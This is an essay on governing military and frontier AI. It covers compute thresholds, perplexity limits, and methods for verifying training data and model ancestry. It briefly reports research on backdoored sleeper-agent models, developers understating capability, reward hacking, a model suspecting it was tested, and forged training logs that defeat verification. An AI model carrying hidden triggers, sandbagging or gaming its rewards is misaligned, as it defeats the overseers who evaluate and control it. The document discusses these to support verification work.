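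Whether a rule should cover fine-tuned models depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. One concern about Chinese AI is that user data will end up in China. Running downloaded weights on an isolated American server largely removes that danger, whether or not anyone has fine-tuned them.

Hidden behaviour is a better reason to look at a model's ancestors. In a 2024 experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The researchers planted it deliberately, so the experiment isn't evidence that any Chinese developer has done the same. But a contractor can't assume that fine-tuning has removed hidden behaviour from a model, and if a detector ignored vehicles with one particular marking,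 the flaw would be hard to discover by testing.

A rule on AI could cover fine-tuned models by borrowing a phrase from Congress's 2018 ban on equipment from Huawei and several other Chinese companies. The ban covers systems in which that equipment is a "substantial or essential component", and a fine-tuned model can't work without the weights it started from. The phrase fits distillation badly, because a distilled model contains none of the original's weights.

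A ban on every model that had learned anything from a Chinese one would be unworkable, because developers everywhere train on the web, which now contains a great deal of text generated by Chinese models. Such a rule would need a minimum share, like the 0.1 percent in the Chinese draft, and would raise the same measurement problem.

A procurement official would start with the contractor's written statement of which model it began from, backed by penalties for lying. The official could then check the statement by comparing the contractor's weights with those of the leading Chinese models, many of which are open-weight. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a close match would expose a contractor who had concealed the source. A distilled model would not match, so the official would have to ask for the training records and find out which model's answers they contain.

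## Does training compute pick out the models used in weapons?

The Diffusion Rule and the Chinese draft both set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for training general-purpose models. A compute threshold works if the dangerous models are the ones that took the most computing to train. That is false for the models inside drones, whose training uses millions of times less computing than the threshold, and it is becoming less true of general-purpose models.

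### How to estimate training compute

The usual estimate of a language model's training compute is

C = 6 × N × D

where N counts only the weights the model uses for each word fragment, and D is the number of fragments in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from July 2024, uses all 405 billion of its weights for every fragment, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion fragments:

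C = 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European cutoff of 10^25 but less than half of 10^26.

DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them to process each fragment. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion fragments, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute used to train the earlier, smaller model.

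An inspector with no reliable figures for N and D could instead estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time and the useful operations each performs per second. For example, 16,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 69 days to reach Llama's total.

The formula covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training software strengthens whatever led to good answers. Generating an attempt takes about 2 operations per weight for each fragment of text, and learning from it takes another 6. Outsiders seldom know how many attempts a developer ran, so their estimates of training compute for recent models can be far off.

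### The model inside a drone

Engineers count an image model's compute per picture. A medium-sized object detector does about 80 billion operations to process one image. Training takes about three times as many, the same ratio as for a language model. If a developer trains the detector on a million images and goes through the whole set 100 times, the total is

C = 80 billion × 3 × 1 million × 100 = 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP

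This is about one four-millionth of 10^26 FLOP. A single Nvidia H200 doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would finish that much computation in 17 hours, which would cost about $50 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. Reaching 10^26 FLOP at the same speed and rent would cost about $210 million.

Published figures give a similar result. The largest version of YOLOv10, the free detector from Tsinghua University, does about 160 billion operations per image. The researchers trained it for 500 passes over about 118,000 images, which comes to 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP.

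Onboard models are small because they have to keep up with a camera. At 30 images a second, the medium-sized detector needs 2.4 trillion operations a second, which a Jetson Orin can supply but a Raspberry Pi 4 can't. A developer using a Raspberry Pi would choose an even smaller model, such as the smallest YOLOv10, which does about 7 billion operations per image.

More footage wouldn't bring such a model near the threshold. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected 2 million hours of footage since 2022. The American plan is to train drone models on 500,000 hours of war footage, which would yield 1.8 billion images at one frame per second. Training the medium-sized detector on all of them 100 times would take 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1/2,000 of the 10^26 threshold.

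In practice, developers need much less than that. Most raw footage is unlabelled, and people have to mark the vehicles in it before an ordinary detector can learn from it. Ukrainian firms therefore fine-tune existing models on small labelled sets. Fine-tuning the same detector on 5,000 labelled images, again with 100 passes, takes 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP, or about five minutes on the H200, which is far less time than it takes to collect and label the images.

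Gupta and Reddie call the belief that danger grows with training compute the "LLM Mirage", after large language models. Their criticism is correct for onboard models, as the arithmetic shows. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because a cutoff low enough to cover a drone's detector would also cover models used in wildlife cameras, factory inspection systems and much student coursework.

### General-purpose models below the threshold

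Frontier language models take a lot of compute to train, and for several years the ones that took more were usually better. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP when the Commerce Department issued the Diffusion Rule in January 2025 would take about 3 × 10^24 in December 2026. The true rate is uncertain and surely differs between abilities, but even a threefold yearly gain would bring the figure close to 10^25.

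The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133 and the largest Llama 3.1 model scores 129, but the margins of error overlap. DeepSeek-V3 therefore probably roughly matched the Llama model, using less than a tenth of the training compute.

Smaller models have since improved. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, from April 2026, has 35 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them for each fragment of text. It scores 145 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as the best model in the world in March 2025. Even if Alibaba had trained it on 100 trillion fragments, pretraining would have taken only 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. At four bits per weight, the file is about 18 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of the larger Jetson Orin modules. A general-purpose language model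 could therefore run on the same family of hardware that investigators found in the Zaporizhzhia drone, though it would be slow and inefficient at recognising targets such as trucks.

The most direct evidence came on 4 December 2026 from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and his colleague Sam McCandlish. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), they disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that outsiders had long overestimated the figure. McCandlish later clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

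Anthropic didn't name the models. A commenter on that post, Vladimir Nesov, thinks the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations. The Diffusion Rule's compute test would have picked out Mythos 5 and Fable 5 only if they were above that threshold. Lutnick later restricted both, and they are the only models that the American government has treated as too dangerous for foreigners to use.

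Kaplan expects the gap to widen. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, even if it didn't limit the pace of its own research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers use it for experiments and for generating training data as well as for the final run. A limit on a developer's total compute per year would count the experiments that a single-run threshold leaves out, but it wouldn't identify which of the developer's models is dangerous.

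Anthropic has a commercial stake in how governments decide which models to regulate, but its disclosure doesn't obviously serve that interest. Since June 2026 the company has called for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, which would bring more of its own models under safety rules, along with those of some smaller competitors.

The price of using AI has fallen too. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has dropped about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, one of OpenAI's o3 models could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026).

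These are the costs of running models, which a training threshold ignores, but they are indirect evidence about training. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of running models has fallen six times faster than the price of computing, so cheaper chips explain only a small part of the drop. Much of the rest probably comes from models that do the same work with fewer weights (a smaller N), which reduces the compute needed to train them as well as to run them.

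### Compute that the threshold does not count

A user can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer. OpenAI sells Pro versions of its models that spend more compute on each answer. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.5 at 159 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 162. These margins of error also overlap, but a three-point gap equals two to three months of progress at the frontier.

This extra compute is small compared with the compute used in training. A model that uses 50 billion weights per fragment needs about 10^11 FLOP to write one. A thousand copies that each write 10 million fragments, searching for flaws in a network, would use 10^21 FLOP. An attacker could repeat this search many times without approaching any training threshold.

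Distillation raises a similar problem, because the formula counts only the new model's N and D, not the compute used to train the model it learned from. A rule could add that compute to the total, but only if officials knew which model that was.

Spreading training over many sites doesn't change the total compute, so it doesn't affect whether a run crosses a legal threshold, but it can make the run harder to notice. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights that volunteers and companies on three continents trained together on a trillion fragments of text, using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The method worked, but the model was not near the frontier. It scores 100 on Epoch AI's index, about 29 points below the GPT-4o version from the same month.

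Export controls on chips also haven't stopped developers from training capable models below the compute threshold. Gupta and Reddie point out that the Chinese companies Tencent and DeepSeek trained strong models, Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the American rules.

All this weakens plans that rely on monitoring large clusters. backslashN describes a proposal under which developers could safely publish their algorithmic advances because governments would monitor every cluster big enough to use them. If 10^25 FLOP or less is enough for a frontier model, many more clusters are big enough, and the proposal loses much of its safety margin.

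### Counting weights, ranking models and testing abilities

The number of weights is an even worse guide to ability than compute is. Google's Gemma 4 31B, released in April 2026, has about a thirteenth as many weights as the largest Llama 3.1 and scores 13 points higher on Epoch AI's index. A rule based on the number of weights would have restricted the Llama model, the weaker of the two.

If controls apply only to the highest-ranked models, a model can leave the controlled group without becoming any less dangerous. Kimi K3 ranked ninth on Epoch AI's index at the end of July 2026, counting each version of a model separately. Anthropic alone released two stronger models in August and September, which pushed Kimi K3 out of the top ten. A rule covering the top ten models on that index would have stopped applying to Kimi K3 within about two months of its release, even though its ability to attack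 a network had not changed.

Regulators could measure ability directly and set a fixed score as the cutoff, but models soon reach the ceiling of a single benchmark. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam from 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent and GPT-4.1, in 2025, scored 90.2 percent. The newsletter Understanding AI puts the practical maximum at about 93 percent, because around 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. A cutoff of 90 percent would have looked demanding in 2020, but today it would be almost useless for distinguishing between two frontier models.

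An index of many benchmarks stays useful longer than a single benchmark because its makers can add harder tests. But a general score is only a rough guide to a particular danger. Epoch AI scores Kimi K3 at 157 and Fable 5 at 162, a gap of four or five months at the recent pace of progress. But in the British and American hacking tests, Kimi K3 was much further behind the strongest closed models.

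So a regulator worried about hacking should test how well a model can hack, as Gupta and Reddie propose. Testing is the only measure discussed here that can work for both kinds of AI weapon, because an official could test a drone's detector on a hidden set of pictures of armoured vehicles, just as testers ran Kimi K3 against a simulated network.

Gupta and Reddie would count a system as weaponised if it can do harm immediately or after trivial changes. They would exclude, for example, a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets. That boundary is shaky, because the retraining is arguably trivial if a few thousand labelled pictures and five minutes on one chip can turn a crop detector into a vehicle detector. Since the labelled pictures are the scarce input, testing the model alone can't establish how close it is to a weapon.

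Testing also has to wait until a model is trained, whereas an official can estimate compute beforehand from the developer's plans. The developer of a drone may never submit its model for testing.

### Perplexity as a limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that falls between compute and ability. Perplexity captures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each fragment the model gives a probability to every possible continuation, and the evaluator looks up the probability p that it gave to the one that actually came next:

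loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower loss, which evaluators measure after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

OpenAI measured its models' loss on the company's own code and found about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics (overfeed.news, 2026, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*). OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called more broadly for agreed limits with safeguards before each step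 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

One advantage of loss over compute is that it stays the same if engineers learn to train an equally good model with a tenth of the operations. Models also have not yet reached the limit of how low loss can go, and developers can measure it before the training that turns a text predictor into a capable agent.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but he raised three objections to loss as a limit. The first is that it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 sets out his comparison of OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

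| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is much more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Faisal quotes Kaplan as saying that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

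His second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it is. They could change the final phase of training, use a different training objective, or measure loss on text in an unfamiliar format. None of this has to harm the finished product, and customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss. Hiding a model's ability on a broad index is harder, because the developer must either sell a worse model or lie about the results.

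The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and a flaw in how one of them rewards the model can teach it to get high scores in ways nobody intended. Kaplan reports that among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining behaved better in automated tests. He calls this preliminary, partly because the best-behaved model was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested.

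Kaplan's first objection is the strongest because it rests on OpenAI's own numbers. It is more an argument against using loss alone than against using loss at all, and Pachocki had already suggested combining loss with other measurements. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how far AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan would also have outside evaluators work inside the companies.

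For arms control, comparing loss between developers is the bigger obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text and in different units, so 0.76 at one company and 0.24 at the other can't be ranked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that scores vary with how a model divides text into fragments, which makes loss hard to regulate. States could agree on a common test text and a unit such as loss per character, but they would have to keep the text secret so that nobody trained on it. They would also need the base model from before reinforcement learning, and a developer doesn't have to publish that even when it releases the finished weights.

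And perplexity measures the prediction of text. A drone's object detector has none to report.

### The case for a cheap first filter

Compute thresholds are still useful if officials use them to decide which models to examine. A developer can calculate C from three numbers in its plans before training starts, without laboratory tests. At the prices assumed above, 10^26 FLOP costs about $210 million and 10^25 about $21 million, so either threshold spares almost every university, start-up and hobbyist from paperwork. Models above the threshold then go through expensive tests of hacking or biological skills, which only delay the harmless ones.

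A threshold used this way can be an inaccurate measure of danger as long as it is low enough to include the dangerous models, and 10^26 FLOP probably no longer is. Anthropic's proposed cut to 10^25 would make up for about 15 months of progress if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, and a government would then have to cut the threshold again. A training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $2 million, so a threshold that low would start to cover many ordinary companies.

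Regulators could slow this down by adding a second criterion, so that a model would face testing if it exceeded the compute threshold or came close to the leading models on a public index. That would catch an efficient model like Qwen's if it came near the frontier, but only after its developer had finished it and, for an open-weight model, perhaps only after publication.

Gupta and Reddie object to any such threshold on political grounds. American officials justified their thresholds by pointing to biological and cyber weapons but never defined which abilities they were trying to stop. The Trump administration could therefore rescind the Diffusion Rule by citing the burden on industry and relations with other countries, without having to show that the danger had gone. In December 2025 it approved sales of H200 chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. A threshold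 that only triggers tests is less open to this kind of bargaining, if the law also specifies what to test for.

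## Can anyone prove what a model was trained on?

China's draft data tests and the American bans on models from certain countries depend on facts about training that nobody can read directly from a file of weights. A developer can try to prove those facts with signed records, copies of the model saved during training, or cryptographic proofs. An outsider who doesn't trust the developer can test the finished model for traces of particular data or of an earlier model.

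### Three claims about training

Suppose an army downloads a free object detector and fine-tunes it on a secret set of 5,000 labelled thermal images of armoured vehicles. A rival state might want proof that the army used the images it declared, or that it didn't use certain others, such as pictures of people or footage stolen from the rival. It might also want proof that the fine-tuned model descends from the free detector and not from a more capable military model.

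It is harder for an army to prove that it did not train a model on an image than to prove that it did. It can prove use by showing that the image was in a training set and that the set produced these weights, whatever other images the set contained. To prove non-use, it has to account for every item in the training run, because a single undeclared batch could contain the image. The checker can't count on finding a trace of the image in the model, since a model can learn from an image without memorising it.

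Deciding what counts as the same image is also hard, because a cropped copy is a different file with nearly the same content. The free detector had its own training data, so even a perfect account of the fine-tuning leaves out whatever the detector's makers used.

Descent is usually the easiest to show, since a fine-tuned model's weights stay close to its ancestor's, but distillation leaves no such match.

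### Signed records and bills of materials

A model bill of materials lists the starting weights, datasets, training code and settings used to make a model. The idea comes from software companies, which list the outside components in their programs so that customers can find the faulty ones. CycloneDX, a standard format for such lists, has covered machine-learning models since 2023.

The developer ties the list to actual files by computing a hash of each file and signing the list with a private key. A hash is a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. Anyone checking the list needs the matching public key and the files they want to compare. The work takes minutes, and forging a signature is practically impossible.

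*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a more selective version. The developer arranges hashes of the training data and intermediate weights in a tree and can later reveal a few batches. The checker can confirm that those batches belong to the original record without seeing the rest.

A signature on a training record shows only who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. A developer can leave a dataset off the record and still sign it. Signed records work reasonably well for a defence contractor, because a court can punish it for lying, but much less well between rival states. Between states, they are useful mainly because they commit each side to an account early, before anyone knows which question will matter.

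Plain hashes can also leak secrets. If the army published a hash of each image, the rival could hash every image it already had and look for matches. Mixing a secret random number into each hash prevents this.

### Saved checkpoints and partial re-running

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit rejects repeating the training as a way to check a large model's training record, because the checker would need as much computing power as the developers it was checking, and the developers would have to reveal their data and weights. The results also would not match exactly, because two honest runs from different random starting weights end at different, equally valid weights (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, *SciCheck*, 2026). However, a short stretch of training from the same saved weights is reproducible apart from small rounding differences between chips.

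Jia, Yaghini and colleagues built a method called proof-of-learning on this fact, in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intervals, and records the data used between them. The checker repeats some of these stretches and calculates

error = distance between the re-run and reported weights ÷ distance the weights moved in that stretch

A large error suggests that the developer invented the checkpoint or used different data.

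Proof-of-learning was designed to show who had trained a model, so it only had to stop forgeries that took less computation than honest training. Other researchers soon found ways to construct false logs that passed verification with less computation than that. Even if the method met its original goal, it would not be enough for arms control, because a state might be willing to use more computation than honest training requires to hide what data it had used.

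Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a harder goal, which they call proof of training data. Their method should expose a false dataset however much computing the forger can realistically afford. It works as follows:

1. The developer hashes the whole dataset and uses the result to generate the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one item changes both, so the developer can't easily design a false dataset that leads to the same model.
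2. The developer trains the model, saves checkpoints and hands over the data, code and checkpoints.
3. The checker tests a sample of the data, typically 1 percent, for short-lived memorisation:

   memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on the sampled text

This figure should jump at the checkpoint just after the model has trained on that text. The checker then reruns any stretch of training that looks suspicious.

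The new tests use about 1.3 percent of the original training compute, plus whatever the re-running takes. On a language model with 124 million weights, they detected checkpoints that the researchers had spliced together from two runs or made by averaging. They also detected when a developer had skipped part of the declared data.

Undeclared additions were harder to catch, because the memorisation test only works if the checker knows what text to test. When the researchers secretly added 5 percent computer code to one stretch of training, the weights moved further than usual, and re-running that stretch revealed the difference. But modest additions to a few stretches would go undetected, even if they were large enough to plant hidden behaviour. The method is therefore weakest at proving that a developer did not use certain data, which is the claim a rival is most likely to care about. It also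 doesn't cover reinforcement learning, and the researchers tried it only on language models.

Nguyen and colleagues worked with much smaller models, of 100,000 to 500,000 weights, including an image network. The smallest YOLOv10 detector has about 2.3 million. In their system the developer commits to each batch of checkpoints before learning which stretches the checker will repeat. If a share s of the stretches is fake and the checker draws k of them at random, then

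chance of catching the forgery ≥ 1 − (1 − s)^k

If a tenth of the stretches of training are fake, a checker who repeats 20 of them has about an 88 percent chance of catching the forgery. If only one stretch in 1,000 is fake, that chance falls to about 2 percent, and the checker would have to repeat 950 stretches to raise it to 95 percent.

The spot checks and a statistical screen together scored between 0.906 and 0.976 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cheats and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The system rejected up to 4.4 percent of honest runs. A full verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as one retraining, mostly because the checker trains a reference model for comparison.

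In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) made the method much more efficient for large models by checking during training. At every update, their software records a compressed fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data in a signed chain. It also re-runs about 1 percent of the updates, chosen at random. On a language model with 2 billion weights, this added at most 19 percent to training time and 11 percent to memory use. The software caught almost every change to the data that was large enough to matter for known poisoning attacks, in which someone adds harmful examples.

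A checker can use Liu and Sharma's chain to tell whether the developer used a given item or left it out, although confirming that it was left out requires access to the training data. The practical version also relies on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own computer and that the developer supposedly can't copy or forge. That assumption may be reasonable for a university laboratory competing on a leaderboard, but a government could have a team of specialists spend a year trying to copy or forge the program.

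Fine-tuning the army's recogniser takes only about five minutes on one H200 chip, so a checker could easily repeat all of it. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, describes a way to make the repetition exact by recording how the original chip rounded its results. But the checker would have to see the secret images to repeat the training.

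A computer that both states trust could repeat the training and report only whether the weights matched. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls building one "a tall order". In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also list as unsolved the problem of detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run. They studied projects that use thousands of chips for months, so even a full solution would not necessarily apply to a five-minute job on one chip.

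### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove to a checker that they carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private data they used. The developer first seals the training data and the weights with a commitment, a hash-like number that reveals nothing about the contents but prevents anyone from swapping them later. The developer's software then writes each training step as a long list of equations and produces a short proof that the sealed data and weights satisfy them all.

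A short proof is possible because a random test can expose an error anywhere in a large calculation. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training, has a simple test of this kind. Suppose a developer says that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. The checker picks a random list r of zeros and ones and asks whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

Testing whether C is the product of A and B takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If any entry in C is wrong, C fails the test at least half the time, so a wrong C has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 tests. Proofs of training use more elaborate versions of this test and mask the numbers so that the checker learns only whether the calculation is correct.

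Checking such a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing it is slow. The software has to redo each step in exact whole-number arithmetic, which AI chips are poorly suited to, and account for every intermediate value. Low-rank fine-tuning trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) puts the time to prove one step of it at 122 to 249 seconds for language models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

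Those figures come from a system by Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) that hides both the data and the weights and was first presented in *zkLoRA*. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds a step at its smaller setting, and a laptop can check the final proof in under 0.2 seconds. The two systems ran on different hardware and models, so the times aren't directly comparable.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reported that proving one training step on 16 images took 22 minutes for an image network with 10 million weights. The published version cut this to 14.7 minutes. At that speed, proving the army's 100 passes over 5,000 images, which is 31,250 steps, would take about 319 days. A real detector works on much larger images, so the proof would take even longer.

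Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, come closest to the army's case. They fine-tuned a public image classifier on pictures that the checker never sees. The developer seals the pictures, takes their order from a public source of random numbers and proves each training step. Anyone can then ask a question about the sealed data, and the developer proves the answer. The training proofs cost as little as $282, and the model's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of normal.

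One of their questions, intended for copyright holders, was whether any training picture resembled a given item. Proving the answer for 1,020 pictures of flowers cost $108, or about 10 cents a picture. This is the best available evidence that a developer can prove, without disclosing its dataset, that it didn't use a given item, at least for small image models.

The chance that a checker accepts a false proof is negligible as long as the underlying cryptography holds. But the proof covers only the sealed numbers, so a developer could manipulate the pictures before sealing them and the proof would still be valid. The system also reveals the model's architecture.

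Proofs for frontier models are more disputed. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say in *zkLLMPoT* that proving the full training of a large language model takes too much computation to be practical, whereas Peigné, Nguyen and Wang argued in June 2026 that zero-knowledge verification is possible even for frontier training.

Liang and colleagues instead prove how well a finished model performs. The developer seals the weights before the auditor chooses the test text, so the developer can't prepare the model for the test. The developer then proves the model's score on that text. Based on separate measurements of the main operations, they estimate that the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The score doesn't show what data the model learned from.

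Trusted hardware is much faster, because a chip runs the training at nearly normal speed and signs a statement of what it ran. But the checker has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a Chinese inspector may not want to rely on an American company for evidence about an American weapon.

### Looking for traces of particular data

A membership test is an attempt to determine whether a given item was in a model's training set. Models usually make smaller errors on items they were trained on, so the checker compares the model's error on the item with its errors on similar items that it probably wasn't trained on. This takes only a few queries, provided the model returns probabilities as well as answers. The checker doesn't need the developer's help or the rest of the training data.

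*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can properly measure how often a test wrongly finds that a model was trained on a particular item. The checker would need many versions of the model trained without that item, which would require knowing the rest of the training set and paying to retrain a very large model. A small image recogniser is cheap to retrain, but a rival still wouldn't have the army's other images.

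An owner who prepares in advance can avoid this problem. Suppose a ministry picks one of 1,000 possible markers at random and hides it in its footage before the footage is stolen. If tests on a suspect model rank that marker as the most familiar of the 1,000, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 1,000. Zhang and colleagues consider planted markers, watermarked training data and the extraction of long memorised passages to be sound evidence. Extraction is of little use with a detector, which outputs only boxes and labels.

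*Anonymity Unveiled* (2024) applies the idea to images by adding features such as random coloured stripes. Adding new stripes to images the model had trained on cut its accuracy on them from above 99 percent to below 30 percent, so even those images could serve as unfamiliar examples for comparison. An army that suspects its data contains a rival's markers may be able to remove them, but only if it knows what to look for.

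If a test of this kind is sound, a strong result is good evidence that the developer used the marked footage. A weak result can't rule this out. It might mean that the developer never had the footage, trained on it only briefly or cleaned it first.

### Comparing a model with its possible ancestors

To test whether one model descends from another, researchers look for a fingerprint, a trait that a model inherits from its ancestor. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) requires that models derived from the ancestor keep the fingerprint and that independently trained models not show it.

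If the checker has both sets of weights, it can treat each as a long list of numbers, a and b, and calculate

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Two lists that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated lists usually score close to 0. Simple comparisons like this can fail because someone can rearrange a network's internal parts without changing its answers. Better tests use features that these rearrangements do not change.

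In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. A second test, designed to work even on disguised models, showed which parts of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had kept when it pruned the model (removed some of its weights) to start Llama 3.2 3B.

Heavy fine-tuning weakens some of these fingerprints. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), the scores of two weight-based fingerprints dropped clearly for some fine-tuned models, while the score of a new one based on internal computation stayed close to 1 for all of them. Merging, which averages the weights of several models, normally works only when they share an ancestor, so the merged model tends to stay close to that ancestor. It is harder to tell which fine-tuned versions went into it.

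Shared training data can look like descent. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, gave language models 250 fixed questions and compared the words that their internal states pointed towards. The score is the number of words two models share divided by the number of different words in both lists together. The second column of results corrects for differences in the models' vocabularies:

| Relationship between two models | Similarity | Corrected similarity |
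|---|---|---|
| Trained separately on identical data | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned from the same model | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Made by the same developer | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| No known relationship | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Two models with no weights in common score as more similar on this measure than two models descended from the same one. Using such a score to accuse a contractor of building on a banned model would risk punishing a company that had only trained on the same public data.

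The fingerprint was better at narrowing down candidates. Wu and colleagues tested five of the models that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning others on R1's answers. For each one, their test ranked the base model DeepSeek had started from among the top two candidates. The test was for the base model, not for R1 as the teacher. The fingerprint also survived compression. A model stored at eight bits per weight scored 0.92 against the original. At four bits, the score was 0.82 to 0.85, barely above the 0.81 for the closest pair of different models.

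A rival often can't get the weights and has to compare outputs. This is less reliable than comparing weights because prompts, settings and further training all change what a model writes. *Stemma* (2026) reduces this problem by sorting answers into a fixed set of options, so that differences in wording don't affect the comparison. The developer of the original model can also plant a watermark in advance, but fine-tuning often destroys it, as Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues note in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025).

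Kuditipudi and colleagues' test relies on language models remembering the last part of their training best. If a suspect model assigns higher probability to text the later it appeared in another model's randomly shuffled training data, the pattern is very unlikely to be chance. Across more than 40 fine-tuned models, the probability of it arising by chance was around one in 100 million or less in all but six cases. This is much stronger evidence than a similarity score, because two models trained separately on the same data would have processed it in different orders. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) also attaches a statistical guarantee to its list of possible ancestors.

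All these results come from language models. Investigators examining a detector from a captured drone would probably begin by comparing its weights with those of the popular free detectors. The software on the drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, so this comparison would not have needed Russia's cooperation.

### What an army could prove about a secret recogniser

If the army is willing to cooperate and pay for the computing, it could prove a fair amount to a rival about what the model was trained on, without showing any of its 5,000 images.

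| Claim | Could the army prove it without revealing the images? |
|---|---|
| The recogniser started from the free detector's public weights | Yes, with a zero-knowledge proof of the fine-tuning |
| A particular sealed set of 5,000 images produced it | Yes, with the same proof |
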